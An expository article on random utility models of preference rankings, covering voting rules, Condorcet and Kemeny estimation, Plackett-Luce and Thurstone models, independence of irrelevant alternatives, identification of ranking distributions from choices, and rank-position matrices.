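# Random utility models of preference rankings: attributes, independence and social networks

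## Voters, rankings and voting rules

A random utility model is a statistical model of how people rank things. The data are rankings of the same alternatives by each member of a group, such as citizens ranking candidates, a committee ranking job applicants, or diners ranking kinds of sushi. Researchers may want to explain the rankings, for instance by the voters' ages or the candidates' parties, to predict where a person would have placed alternatives she left out, or to combine the rankings into a single ranking or a single winner for the group. Combining rankings is by far the oldest of these problems, and most of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the field that studies it.

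### Rankings and the distance between them

An *alternative* is one of the m options that voters rank. A *ranking* puts all m in strict order, best first, and an alternative's *rank position* is its place in that order. The rankings of all n voters make up the *profile*. Three alternatives a, b and c allow six rankings, and abc is shorthand for the one with a first and c last. Ten alternatives allow 3,628,800 rankings, far more than most data sets have voters, so counting how often each ranking appears is not enough to learn its probability. This is why a model with only a few parameters is useful in practice.

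The usual measure of how much two rankings differ is the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. If one voter submits abc and another cab, both put a above b, but they disagree about a and c and about b and c, so the distance is 2. The largest possible distance with three alternatives is 3, between abc and its reversal cba; with m alternatives it is m(m − 1)/2, the number of pairs. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalized distance, which is 2/3 for abc and cab. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses the name "swap distance", because the same number counts the swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn one ranking into the other (abc to acb to cab). Disagreements count equally wherever they occur in the rankings, so exchanging the top two alternatives produces the same distance as exchanging the bottom two.

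### Voting rules that disagree

A *voting rule* takes a profile and returns a winner or a collective ranking, sometimes with ties. Two families matter most here.

*Positional scoring rules* award points by rank position and add them up over the voters. Plurality gives one point for a first place only. The Borda rule gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second and so on down to zero. Veto gives a point for every place except the last, so the alternative ranked last by the fewest voters wins. Grossi's examples include Formula One, where each race in effect acted as a voter and, between 1991 and 2002, gave the first six drivers 10, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

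The other family of rules starts from pairwise majorities, counting how many voters place one alternative above the other in each pair. An alternative that beats every rival is a *Condorcet winner*, but one may not exist. If three voters submit abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. Copeland's rule scores an alternative by its pairwise wins minus its pairwise losses, regardless of the margins. Kemeny's rule uses the margins and returns the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings.

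These voting rules are all equivalent to simple majority voting when there are two alternatives, but not when there are three, as a profile of 21 voters shows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 4 | a | c | b |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 7 | c | b | a |

The plurality winner is a, with 8 first places against 7 for c and 6 for b. The Borda winner is b, with 23 points against 22 for c and 18 for a. The pairwise winner is c, which beats both a and b by 11 votes to 10. Copeland's rule therefore also selects c. So does Kemeny's, because the ranking cba has a total distance of 28 from the profile, one less than bca. Veto selects b, as Borda does, since only 4 voters rank b last. The plurality winner does worst by most other standards. More than half the voters rank a last, and it loses to b by 13 to 8.

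Disagreements like this have had consequences, as in a case from the Roman Senate that Grossi retells. The Senate had to decide the fate of a dead consul's freedmen without knowing whether they had killed him. By Grossi's figures, 102 senators favoured acquittal, 101 banishment and 100 execution. Pliny, who was presiding and favoured acquittal, called for a plurality vote, which acquittal would have won even though banishment beat it head to head by 201 to 102. The senators who wanted execution foresaw this and voted for banishment, which won. A submitted ranking can thus differ from the voter's true ranking. The models treated here generally take the submitted ranking as sincere, which is a real weakness where voters can gain from misreporting.

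### Two readings of a vote

Whether a, b or c should win depends partly on what a vote represents. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) starts from the idea that some outcome is correct and each vote is a noisy perception of it. This roughly describes a panel judging which documents are most relevant to a query. If the panellists disagree, at least one of them is mistaken, and the purpose of the vote is to find the correct outcome despite the mistakes.

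A ranking can also be read as a statement of the voter's own taste. If two diners rank sushi differently, neither has made an error, and the purpose of the vote is to find an acceptable compromise between them. Both readings apply to most real elections. Conitzer, in *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks*, gives the example of whether a candidate would work long hours if elected. All the voters may agree that hard work is desirable but differ in their guesses about the candidate, while on other matters their interests diverge.

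### Likelihood and majority rule

On the first reading, voting is a problem of statistical estimation. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, set it up this way in 1785. In the simplest case, one of two alternatives is better, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, greater than one half.

Suppose 100 people vote, 55 for a and 45 for b, and p is 0.6. Because the votes are independent, we can multiply their probabilities. The probability of exactly these ballots is 0.6⁵⁵ × 0.4⁴⁵ if a is the better alternative, and 0.6⁴⁵ × 0.4⁵⁵ if b is. These are the *likelihoods* of the two hypotheses, meaning the probability of the observed data if each hypothesis is true. The first is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times the second. *Maximum likelihood estimation* means choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which here is a.

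In general, the ratio of the likelihoods is p/(1 − p) raised to the power of a's lead over b. This ratio exceeds one whenever a is ahead and p is above one half, so majority rule is the maximum likelihood estimator and can be applied without knowing p. For a given p, only the lead matters, so a 55 to 45 result is exactly as strong evidence for a as a 10 to 0 result. If voters differ in reliability and their reliabilities are known, the estimator becomes a weighted majority.

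The probability that a is better depends on both the likelihoods and how plausible each hypothesis was before the vote. If the two hypotheses were equally plausible, the odds after the vote are 58 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 percent. In that case, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is also the most probable.

In Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Grossi proves this by adding two voters at a time to an odd-sized group. The new voters can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote, and since each is more often right than wrong, they correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time (p = 0.6), the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. A voting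 rule is *accurate in the limit* if it has this property for whole rankings.

For more than two alternatives, Condorcet assumed that there is a true ranking and that each voter judges every pair correctly with the same probability p > 1/2, independently across pairs and voters. Each pair that a voter orders differently from a proposed ranking then multiplies that ranking's likelihood by (1 − p)/p. The most likely ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings, which is the ranking Kemeny's rule selects.

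Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, was the first to identify Condorcet's solution with Kemeny's rule, two centuries after Condorcet. He also corrected Condorcet's claim that an alternative which beats all others by majority is the one most likely to be best. This is not always true, and Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. For the 21 voters above, suppose p is 0.55 and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand. The most likely ranking is then cba, with c on top. But the other ranking headed by c, cab, fits the votes poorly, whereas both rankings headed by b fit fairly well. Adding up the probabilities of the rankings headed by each alternative, the chance of being best is 44 percent for b, 40 percent for c and 16 percent for a. Once p rises above roughly 0.594, c becomes the most likely to be best. So the alternative most likely to be best may not head the most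 likely ranking, and which alternative it is can depend on how reliable the voters are.

### One calculation for both readings

The same arithmetic applies even when a group's members merely have different tastes, because taking logarithms turns the product of independent votes' probabilities into a sum. Each vote then contributes some number of points to each possible outcome, and the outcome with the highest total wins. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, proved that the maximum likelihood rules are exactly the rules of this form, given a technical condition on the points that he calls balance. His scoring rules include not only positional rules but also Kemeny's rule, where the possible outcomes are rankings and each vote gives a ranking more points the closer it is to that vote.

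The points in the sum can measure either how well an outcome explains a vote or how well it pleases the voter. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) includes a theorem that a voting rule maximizes the voters' total utility, for some assignment of utilities, if and only if it is the maximum likelihood estimator for some model of the noise.

The noise model or the utilities in that theorem may be contrived. In *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010) set a stricter requirement, that a single distance between rankings measure both voters' errors and how far a group is from complete agreement. Kemeny's rule meets this requirement with the Kendall tau distance. Borda's rule can be justified in both ways, but the two justifications use different functions.

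Borda's noise model is still reasonable. In the version that Conitzer and Sandholm use, a vote's probability doubles with each place higher it ranks the truly best alternative. With three alternatives, a voter would rank it first, second or third with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Pivato recounts a simple interpretation of the Borda model due to Young, although Elkind and her coauthors thought that the noise models for scoring rules lacked one. The voter compares the best alternative with each rival, choosing correctly with a fixed probability, and orders each pair of rivals by tossing a coin. If that fixed probability is two thirds and cyclic results are discarded, this procedure produces the same doubling.

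Some familiar rules, including Copeland's, cannot be justified as maximum likelihood estimators if votes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Conitzer and Sandholm showed this with a test that splits the voters into two groups. If the same outcome has the highest likelihood in each group, it must also have the highest likelihood in the whole electorate, because the joint likelihood is the product of the two. A rule that can return one outcome for both groups separately and another for the groups together is therefore not a maximum likelihood estimator. Without independence, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for some model, because the model can assign zero probability to every profile on which the rule would return the wrong outcome. Whether a rule can be justified this way therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about the dependence between votes.

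Random utility models also allow both readings. They give each alternative a score that is partly fixed and partly random, and rank the alternatives by score. The random part can represent a voter's error or her personal taste, and the probabilities of the rankings are the same either way. In *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013) used one class of models both to make group decisions and to serve individuals, with a different scheme for questioning voters in each case. If there is a truth, a larger sample brings the estimate closer to it, but if there are only tastes, a larger sample just describes the average taste more exactly. Data can't settle whether the group should act on that average.

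*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) sets out the defects that led the field from Condorcet's model towards random utilities. The probability p is the same for every pair, so voters are as likely to confuse the best alternative with the worst as with the second best. Finding Kemeny's winner is also computationally hard, and no known method does it quickly for every large set of alternatives. Finally, because the model treats each pair separately, it allows a voter to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. With three alternatives, the probability of such a cycle is p(1 − p), so at p = 0.6 nearly a quarter of voters would hold preferences that no ranking can express. Cycles cannot occur if voters rank alternatives by numerical scores.

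## How random utilities produce a distribution over rankings

In a random utility model, a voter's utility for alternative a is U(a) = θ(a) + ζ(a). The mean utility θ(a) is the same for all voters unless the model includes attributes. The noise ζ(a) has mean zero and differs from voter to voter. Voters rank alternatives from highest to lowest utility, so the probability of the ranking abc is the probability that U(a) > U(b) > U(c).

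If the three noise terms are independent, this probability is a nested integral. Write f, g and h for the probability densities of the utilities of a, b and c. Then

P(abc) = ∫ h(z) [ ∫ g(y) [ ∫ f(x) dx ] dy ] dz,

where z runs over all numbers, y over the numbers above z, and x over the numbers above y. In words, fix c's utility at z. The ranking is abc if b's utility lands somewhere above that, at y, and a's lands above y. Independence allows us to multiply the densities, and the integral adds up all the ways this can happen. Azari Soufiani and colleagues give the general formula, which has one layer of integration per alternative. With ten alternatives that means ten layers for each ranking, but the model needs only nine differences between means.

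With ten alternatives, the analyst estimates nine differences in mean utility rather than ten means, because only the order of the utilities matters. Adding the same number to all of a voter's utilities, or doubling them all, does not change her ranking. The analyst can therefore set one mean to zero and fix the spread of the noise by convention. In a location family, the analyst fixes the whole shape of the noise, which may differ between alternatives, and estimates only the means.

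### Thurstone's sensations and Luce's weights

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the idea in 1927 as a theory of how people compare stimuli, such as the loudness of two tones. Each tone produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and the listener names the tone that produces the stronger sensation. Thurstone assumed that the sensations are normally distributed. In his simplest version, with independent noise of equal variance σ², the difference between two noise terms has standard deviation σ√2. The probability that a beats b is then Φ((θ(a) − θ(b))/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Thurstone worked this out only for pairs. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Thurstone chose the normal distribution tentatively and suggested that others test whether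 triangular noise fitted better.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from observable choices instead of unobservable sensations. He proposed a condition on how choice probabilities change when the available alternatives change. He proved that it holds exactly when each alternative a can be given a positive weight w(a) such that the probability of choosing a from any set containing it is w(a) divided by the set's total weight. The statistician R. L. Plackett applied the same rule to whole rankings in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975). In the resulting Plackett-Luce model, a voter uses the rule to choose her first place from all the alternatives, her second from those that remain, and so on.

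Luce had noticed by 1959 that his rule and Thurstone's theory gave almost the same predictions for pairs. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley then found that if Thurstone's noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, his theory gives exactly Luce's probabilities for sets of every size. The Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, has the distribution function exp(−e^(−x)). It looks roughly like a normal curve with a longer right tail, and statisticians know it mainly as a limiting distribution for the largest of many random numbers.

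### A race between alternatives

The easiest proof treats the ranking as a race. Suppose alternative a arrives at a random time T(a) and that the probability it has still not arrived by time t is e^(−w(a)t). This is an exponential waiting time with rate w(a), so alternatives with larger weights tend to arrive sooner. Define the utility as U(a) = −log T(a), which makes the earliest arrival the favourite. The probability that U(a) is at most x is the probability that a arrives no earlier than e^(−x), or exp(−w(a)e^(−x)). That is the Gumbel distribution function moved to the right by log w(a). Racing with exponential waiting times is therefore the same thing as adding Gumbel noise to mean utilities of log w. (The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577, not zero, but the excess is common to all alternatives and cancels.)

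In any short interval, the chances of arrival are proportional to the rates, so a comes first with probability w(a) divided by the sum of the weights. Exponential waiting times also have no memory. Once a has arrived, the further time until b arrives has the same distribution as at the start, and likewise for c, so second place goes to the winner of a fresh race between b and c. The nested integral thus becomes a product:

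P(abc) = w(a)/(w(a) + w(b) + w(c)) × w(b)/(w(b) + w(c)).

With weights of 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c, the six rankings have the following probabilities.

| Ranking | First place × second place | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| acb | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| bac | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 |
| bca | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 |
| cab | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 |
| cba | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 |

The probabilities of the three rankings that place a above b add up to 3/5, which equals the probability of choosing a over b under the weights 3 and 2 when c is not available.

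Yellott proved that distributions other than the Gumbel can also reproduce Luce's probabilities for choices between pairs, although these distributions are strange and have no appeal as a theory of perception. Once the data include choices from three alternatives, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's probabilities, provided that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every alternative.

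He also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker condition than Luce's. A person who may take only one drink should presumably be as likely to choose coffee from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk as from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel version guarantees this. It does so because, in the race, the earliest arrival time among k racers who each have rate w is exponential with rate kw, so the copies multiply all the weights by k and leave their proportions unchanged.

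### Normal noise and the Mallows model

With normal noise, the integral generally has no closed form. For two alternatives, the probability of a ranking is a single value of Φ. For three, it is a two-dimensional normal probability, which has a simple formula only in special cases such as equal means. Larger sets usually require numerical integration or simulation. Azari Soufiani and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they knew of neither an analytical solution nor an efficient algorithm for maximum likelihood in Thurstone's model, though its log-likelihood, like that of Plackett-Luce, is concave in the means.

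The two models make nearly the same predictions about pairs. Suppose a beats b 60 percent of the time and b beats c two thirds of the time, as in the example above. In Luce's model the odds multiply to 3/2 × 2 = 3, so a beats c 75 percent of the time. In Thurstone's model the distances on the normal scale add up to 0.253 + 0.431 = 0.684, so a beats c 75.3 percent of the time. Only a very large experiment could detect the difference.

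The models are easier to tell apart by their probabilities for whole rankings. The table gives these probabilities in percent, with the means set to reproduce those two pairwise figures. The last column is for a voter who applies Luce's rule from the bottom, picking the worst alternative first and then the worse of the remaining two.

| Ranking | Gumbel noise (Plackett-Luce) | Normal noise (Thurstone) | Luce's rule, worst first |
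|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.7 |
| acb | 16.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| bac | 25.0 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| bca | 8.3 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| cab | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| cba | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The first and last columns give the same probabilities for every pair but different probabilities for rankings, so under Luce's rule it matters whether the voter fills in her ballot from the top or from the bottom. The economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proved that if a voter's choices and rankings come from the same random utilities, she builds her ranking by independent successive choices, and the direction in which she works makes no difference, then she must be indifferent between all the alternatives. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, traced this result to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Normal noise is symmetric and avoids the problem. In his computer search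 over three alternatives, the two directions never differed by more than 0.05 in the probability of any ranking, a gap he thought practically impossible to detect in an experiment. This is less obvious for elections or surveys with many thousands of rankings, where the difference of nearly four percentage points for acb ought to be detectable.

The *Mallows model*, which Colin Mallows proposed in 1957, is defined without utilities. It has a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1, and the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to the power of its Kendall tau distance from the centre. If the centre is abc and φ is 1/2, then abc has probability 8/21, acb and bac have 4/21 each, bca and cab have 2/21 each, and cba has 1/21. Condorcet's model with p = 2/3 gives the same probabilities if one discards the voters whose pairwise judgments form a cycle.

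The Mallows model depends only on the number of disagreements with the central ranking, so acb and bac must be equally likely. In Plackett-Luce with weights 3, 2 and 1, bac is 1.5 times as likely as acb, because the ratio of a's weight to b's is smaller than the ratio of b's to c's. The Mallows model cannot represent some neighbours in the central ranking being nearly tied and others far apart. It suits cases where the analyst thinks that voters are imperfectly copying one order and has no reason to expect mistakes in one place more than another.

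### What independence rules out

A random utility model can produce any distribution over rankings if a voter's utilities for different alternatives may depend on one another. To prove this, we can draw a ranking from the desired distribution, then give utility 1 to the alternative in first place, 1/2 to the one in second place, 1/3 to the third and so on. Sorting the alternatives by utility returns the drawn ranking, so each ranking has exactly the desired probability. The utilities in this construction are heavily dependent. With three alternatives, for example, any two of the utilities determine the third.

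*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) showed that a system of probabilities for choices from sets of alternatives can come from random utilities exactly when it can come from a distribution over rankings. So if we observe rankings directly, assuming that voters have random utilities rules out no distribution over rankings. Plackett-Luce and Thurstone's model are testable because of the assumptions they add, mainly that the noise is independent between alternatives.

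Independent utilities cannot produce every distribution over rankings. If the rankings abc, bca and cab are equally likely, then a beats b with probability 2/3, as does b against c and c against a. *On the paradox of three random variables* (Trybuła, 1961) gave the conditions that the pairwise probabilities of three independent variables must satisfy. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) shows that when all three probabilities in the cycle are above one half, these conditions reduce to x + yz ≤ 1, where x is the smallest probability and y and z are the other two. Here the left side is 2/3 + 4/9 = 10/9, which is above 1, so no three independent utilities can produce this distribution. When the three probabilities are equal, the largest value they can take is the positive solution of x + x² = 1, which is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

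Independent variables can form a cycle, and a small example reaches the bound. Suppose a's utility is always 3, b's is 2 with probability 0.618 and 5 otherwise, and c's is 4 with probability 0.618 and 1 otherwise. Then a beats b when b's utility is 2, and c beats a when c's utility is 4, each with probability 0.618. And b beats c when b's utility is 5, or when b's is 2 and c's is 1. The probability of this is 0.382 + 0.618 × 0.382, which is also 0.618.

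The example depends on the three utilities having distributions of quite different shapes. If the noise has the same distribution for every alternative, as in Plackett-Luce and the simplest Thurstone model, the higher-mean alternative in any pair wins more than half of the comparisons. The pairwise probabilities then follow the order of the means and cannot form a cycle. If no two means are equal, a large electorate whose votes follow either model will almost certainly have a Condorcet winner. Fitting these models to an electorate with a real majority cycle will still give a transitive answer.

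Independence excludes few combinations of pairwise probabilities, and mainly those that form majority cycles. Suppose the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a are each picked at random between 0 and 1. Some distribution over rankings produces them when their sum is between 1 and 2, since every ranking satisfies either one or two of the three comparisons. This holds for two thirds of all triples, and Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculated that independent variables can produce 62.8 percent of all triples. The gap is proportionally larger for majority cycles, where all three probabilities are above one half. Cycles that general random utilities can produce make up 2.1 percent of all triples, while those that independent utilities can produce make up only 1.1 percent.

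### Red buses, blue buses and correlated noise

Cycles are fairly rare in practice, and independence more often causes problems when alternatives resemble one another. Luce's condition, known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), requires the odds of choosing a over b to be the same whatever else is available. In Luce's formula those odds are w(a)/w(b), so the weights of other alternatives don't affect them.

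In the standard counterexample to IIA, half of commuters choose a car and half choose a red bus, so the two have equal weights. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. IIA requires the odds between car and red bus to remain 1 to 1, and since the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three alternatives gets one third, and the car's share falls from 50 to 33 percent. But if commuters do not care about colour, the car should keep its 50 percent and the buses should get 25 percent each, which makes the odds between car and red bus 2 to 1.

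The mistake is to draw a commuter's noise for the red bus independently of the noise for the blue bus, which gives buses two chances to rank first. Gumbel noise is not really the cause. When the three means are equal, any independent, identically distributed noise gives the car a probability of one third by symmetry, including normal noise, for which IIA does not hold in general.

The same mistake appears in rankings even when every voter ranks the same list. With equal weights, the Plackett-Luce model puts the car between the two buses in a third of all rankings, although commuters who are indifferent to colour would never put it there. The model also implies that a beats b as often among voters who rank c first as among voters in general. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, a beats b three times in five in both groups. If b and c are parties of the left and a is a party of the right,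 one would expect c's supporters to favour b much more than other voters do, and a table of full rankings shows whether they do.

Econometricians have several ways to fix this problem by allowing positive correlation between the noise terms of similar alternatives. A commuter who likes one bus more than average then tends to like the other more too.

- *Probit* with correlated noise keeps Thurstone's normal distribution and adds correlations between alternatives. If the three means and variances are equal and the two buses' noise terms have correlation ρ, the car comes first with probability 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/2π. That is 33 percent at ρ = 0, 38 percent at 0.5, 43 percent at 0.8 and 50 percent at 1. For larger sets there is usually no formula and the analyst has to simulate.
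- *Nested logit* keeps a closed form by sorting the alternatives into groups, or nests, whose members have correlated noise. A parameter s between 0 and 1 measures how different the members of a nest are. With both buses in one nest and equal means, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^s), which runs from one third at s = 1 to one half as s approaches zero. At s = 0.5 it is 41 percent, and the car falls between the buses in 17 percent of rankings instead of 33. IIA still holds within a nest, and the analyst has to choose the nests.
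- *Mixed logit* lets the weights vary across voters. Suppose that half the commuters give the car a weight of 9 and each bus a weight of 1, while the other half give the car 1 and each bus 9. With one bus, the car gets 50 percent. With two, it gets 9/11 of the first group and 1/19 of the second, which averages to 44 percent. Each commuter satisfies IIA, but the population does not.

Even with correlated noise, a random utility model satisfies *regularity*, meaning that adding an alternative can never raise the choice probability of an existing one. Marketing researchers have long reported decoy effects, in which adding a product that is clearly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more attractive. Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues (2025), in *Random Preference Model*, describe the evidence against IIA as overwhelming, but argue that violations of regularity are confined to extreme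 cases and rarely occur in practice. They show that a general distribution over rankings can reproduce moderate decoy effects without violating regularity. If they are right, the case against IIA is much stronger than the case against random utility models in general.

One could also merge the two buses into a single alternative called "bus". This works for the buses but can fail for other categories. In *Random Utility with Aggregation*, Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026) studied categories such as "beef" or "any other breakfast", whose contents differ between consumers in ways the analyst cannot see. Choices between such categories may fit no random utility model of the categories, even if every consumer has an ordinary ranking of the underlying goods. They found that the problem disappears if the members of a category sit next to one another in everyone's ranking, as the two buses do, or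 if the contents of the category do not vary with what else is on offer. When they simulated data that broke both conditions and fitted a logit model to the categories, the estimates sometimes put two alternatives in the wrong order.

### What full rankings identify

We can estimate the distribution over rankings by counting the complete rankings in a large enough sample, but we cannot recover the utilities this way. Adding the same noise to all of a voter's utilities leaves her ranking unchanged, so, as Yellott pointed out, a model with independent normal noise is indistinguishable from infinitely many models with correlated and non-normal noise. He concluded that choices cannot identify the distribution of the noise without an assumption of independence. Rankings are of limited further help. In his 1980 paper, he considered models that fix the joint distribution of the noise and leave only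 the means free, and proved that if two such models agree on all choices from n alternatives, they also agree on all rankings of them.

Choice probabilities do not always determine even the order of the mean utilities. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) takes as its benchmark the classical case of exchangeable noise, where swapping two alternatives leaves the joint distribution of the noise terms unchanged. In that case, the alternative that people choose more often has the higher mean. With other noise, different orders of the means can produce the same choice probabilities. In the bus example, suppose the car's mean is slightly below that of the buses, whose noise is perfectly correlated. The car still gets almost half of the first places and each bus only about a quarter, so a ranking by first places would put the car on top.

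Many data sets contain choices instead of rankings, such as what shoppers bought from the range in each store. With three alternatives, the choice probabilities determine the distribution over rankings if the data cover every possible set. The probability of abc equals the probability that b beats c, minus the probability that b comes first of all three. In the Plackett-Luce example this is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is the correct value.

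With four alternatives this no longer works, as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed in 1998. Suppose half of one population has the ranking abcd and the other half badc, while half of a second population has abdc and the other half bacd. The two populations have no ranking in common, yet they make the same choices in the same proportions from every possible set. Whenever a or b is available, everyone chooses one of them. Both populations split evenly between a and b when both are available, and between c and d when only those are available. But everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d in the first population, and nobody does in the second. Choice proportions cannot distinguish the two populations, but a complete ranking from each person would.

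The ambiguity arises because the rankings abcd and badc have the same two alternatives on top and the same two at the bottom, but order each pair differently. Exchanging their bottom halves gives abdc and bacd, and every choice probability stays the same. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, used this observation to develop a test for whether a given distribution over rankings is the only one that fits the choices. When it is not, bounds may still be available, which Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) calculate by linear programming. In the example, the share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d could be anything from zero to one half.

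Another response is to rule out rankings in advance, but this works only if one rules out a great many. Chambers and Turansick (2025) proved in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that with five alternatives, choices can identify the distribution only if at least half of the 120 possible rankings are excluded. With nine alternatives, more than 99.5 percent must be excluded. They also showed that choices identify the distribution if every subset of the permitted rankings contains a ranking with a set of top alternatives that no other ranking in the subset shares. The four rankings in Fishburn's example do not meet this condition, because each ranking shares every one of its top sets with another of the four. The cyclic family that begins with abc, bca and cab is identified for any number of alternatives.

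The exclusions sometimes come from theory. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that choices identify the distribution of preferences if the alternatives are lotteries over money and everyone maximizes expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) extended this result to people who are also averse to disappointment, which adds one parameter per person. Under weighted expected utility, a similarly modest generalization, the distribution is identified with three prizes but not with four or more. So a small number of parameters does not guarantee identification, and each class of preferences seems to need its own proof.

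All of these results assume that the set of alternatives a person faces is unrelated to her preferences. This is often doubtful, since shops, for example, stock what their customers like. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) reports that, without restrictions on how alternatives and preferences are related, every possible data set is consistent with some distribution over rankings. Choices then can't refute random utility, though they still narrow down the possible distributions. Complete rankings of one fixed list avoid this problem because every voter faces the same alternatives.

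When the sets are unrelated to preferences, choices do determine the probability that each alternative holds each rank. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that two distributions over rankings that imply the same choice probabilities from every set also give each alternative the same probability of being first, second, third and so on. In both of Fishburn's populations, a and b are each first half the time and second half the time, and c and d split third and fourth place in the same way.

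## What the distribution of rank positions shows and omits

The *rank-position matrix* gives the probability that each alternative comes first, second, third and so on. For the Plackett-Luce model with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, we can calculate each entry by adding the probabilities of the rankings that put the alternative in that position. For example, a comes second in bac and cab, so its probability of second place is 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.35.

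| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| c | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Each row sums to one because a voter gives every alternative exactly one place, and each column sums to one because every place holds exactly one alternative. Any table of non-negative numbers with these sums is the matrix of some distribution over rankings. Boehmer, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections*, build an election from a table of vote counts. They find a ranking that uses only positive entries, which always exists, add a voter with that ranking, subtract her vote from the table, and repeat until the table is empty.

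Positional scoring rules require only this matrix, because an alternative's score depends only on how many voters rank it in each position. In the example, a's expected Borda score per voter is 2 × 0.50 + 0.35 = 1.35, compared with 1.07 for b and 0.58 for c. Plurality uses only the first column, and veto uses only the last.

### Many distributions, one matrix

Each row and column of the matrix must sum to one, so with m alternatives (m − 1)² entries can vary freely. With ten alternatives, the matrix has 81 free numbers, whereas a distribution over rankings has 3,628,799. With three alternatives, the matrix has four and the distribution has five, so one number is lost.

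That number measures how cyclic the preferences are. If three voters with the rankings acb, bac and cba switch to abc, bca and cab, the matrix stays the same, because they still put each alternative once in each place. But a gains a vote against b, b gains one against c, and c gains one against a.

Suppose all six rankings of a, b and c are equally likely. If we shift the probability of acb, bac and cba equally to abc, bca and cab, we get the cyclic distribution, in which those three rankings each have probability 1/3. Every entry of the rank-position matrix is 1/3 under both distributions, but the uniform distribution ties every pair, while the cyclic one produces a majority cycle.

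The same change can also alter the result of an election without a cycle. In the profile of 21 voters from the first section, c was the Condorcet winner, beating a and b by 11 votes to 10. Changing three voters' rankings in this way makes b the Condorcet winner, with 12 votes to 9 against a and 11 to 10 against c. Plurality still selects a, and Borda and veto still select b, because the matrix is the same.

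The matrix sometimes determines the Condorcet winner. In the Plackett-Luce example, the probability that a beats b is 0.60, and it stays between 0.52 and 0.67 for every distribution with the same matrix. The probability that a beats c is at least 0.68. Both probabilities always exceed one half, so a is the Condorcet winner under all of these distributions.

Boehmer and colleagues studied how much the matrix leaves open in larger elections. They were interested in *maps of elections*, which show each election as a point and place elections with similar rank-position matrices close together, so two very different elections can land on the same point. Their map contained 480 artificial elections with 8 candidates and 80 voters each, generated from a range of statistical models. Of these elections, 94 had no Condorcet winner, but the matrix ruled one out in only 2 cases. Given only the matrix,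 an average of 2.6 candidates could have been the Condorcet winner, and for 120 matrices four or more could have been.

They also generated pairs of elections with the same matrix and measured the distance between them as the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one election into the other, allowing any renaming of candidates and any pairing of voters. For about half of the matrices, the most distant pair they found was more than 20 percent of the maximum possible distance apart for elections of that size. These matrices were the closest to the one in which every candidate is equally common in every place. The true distances may be higher, since they tried only 100 pairs per matrix. When voters nearly agree, elections with the same matrix can differ much less.

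The matrix preserves some kinds of structure well. In a *single-peaked* election, the candidates can be placed along a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter's top k candidates are next to one another for every k. Boehmer and colleagues found that every election in their collection whose matrix could have come from a single-peaked election was itself single-peaked.

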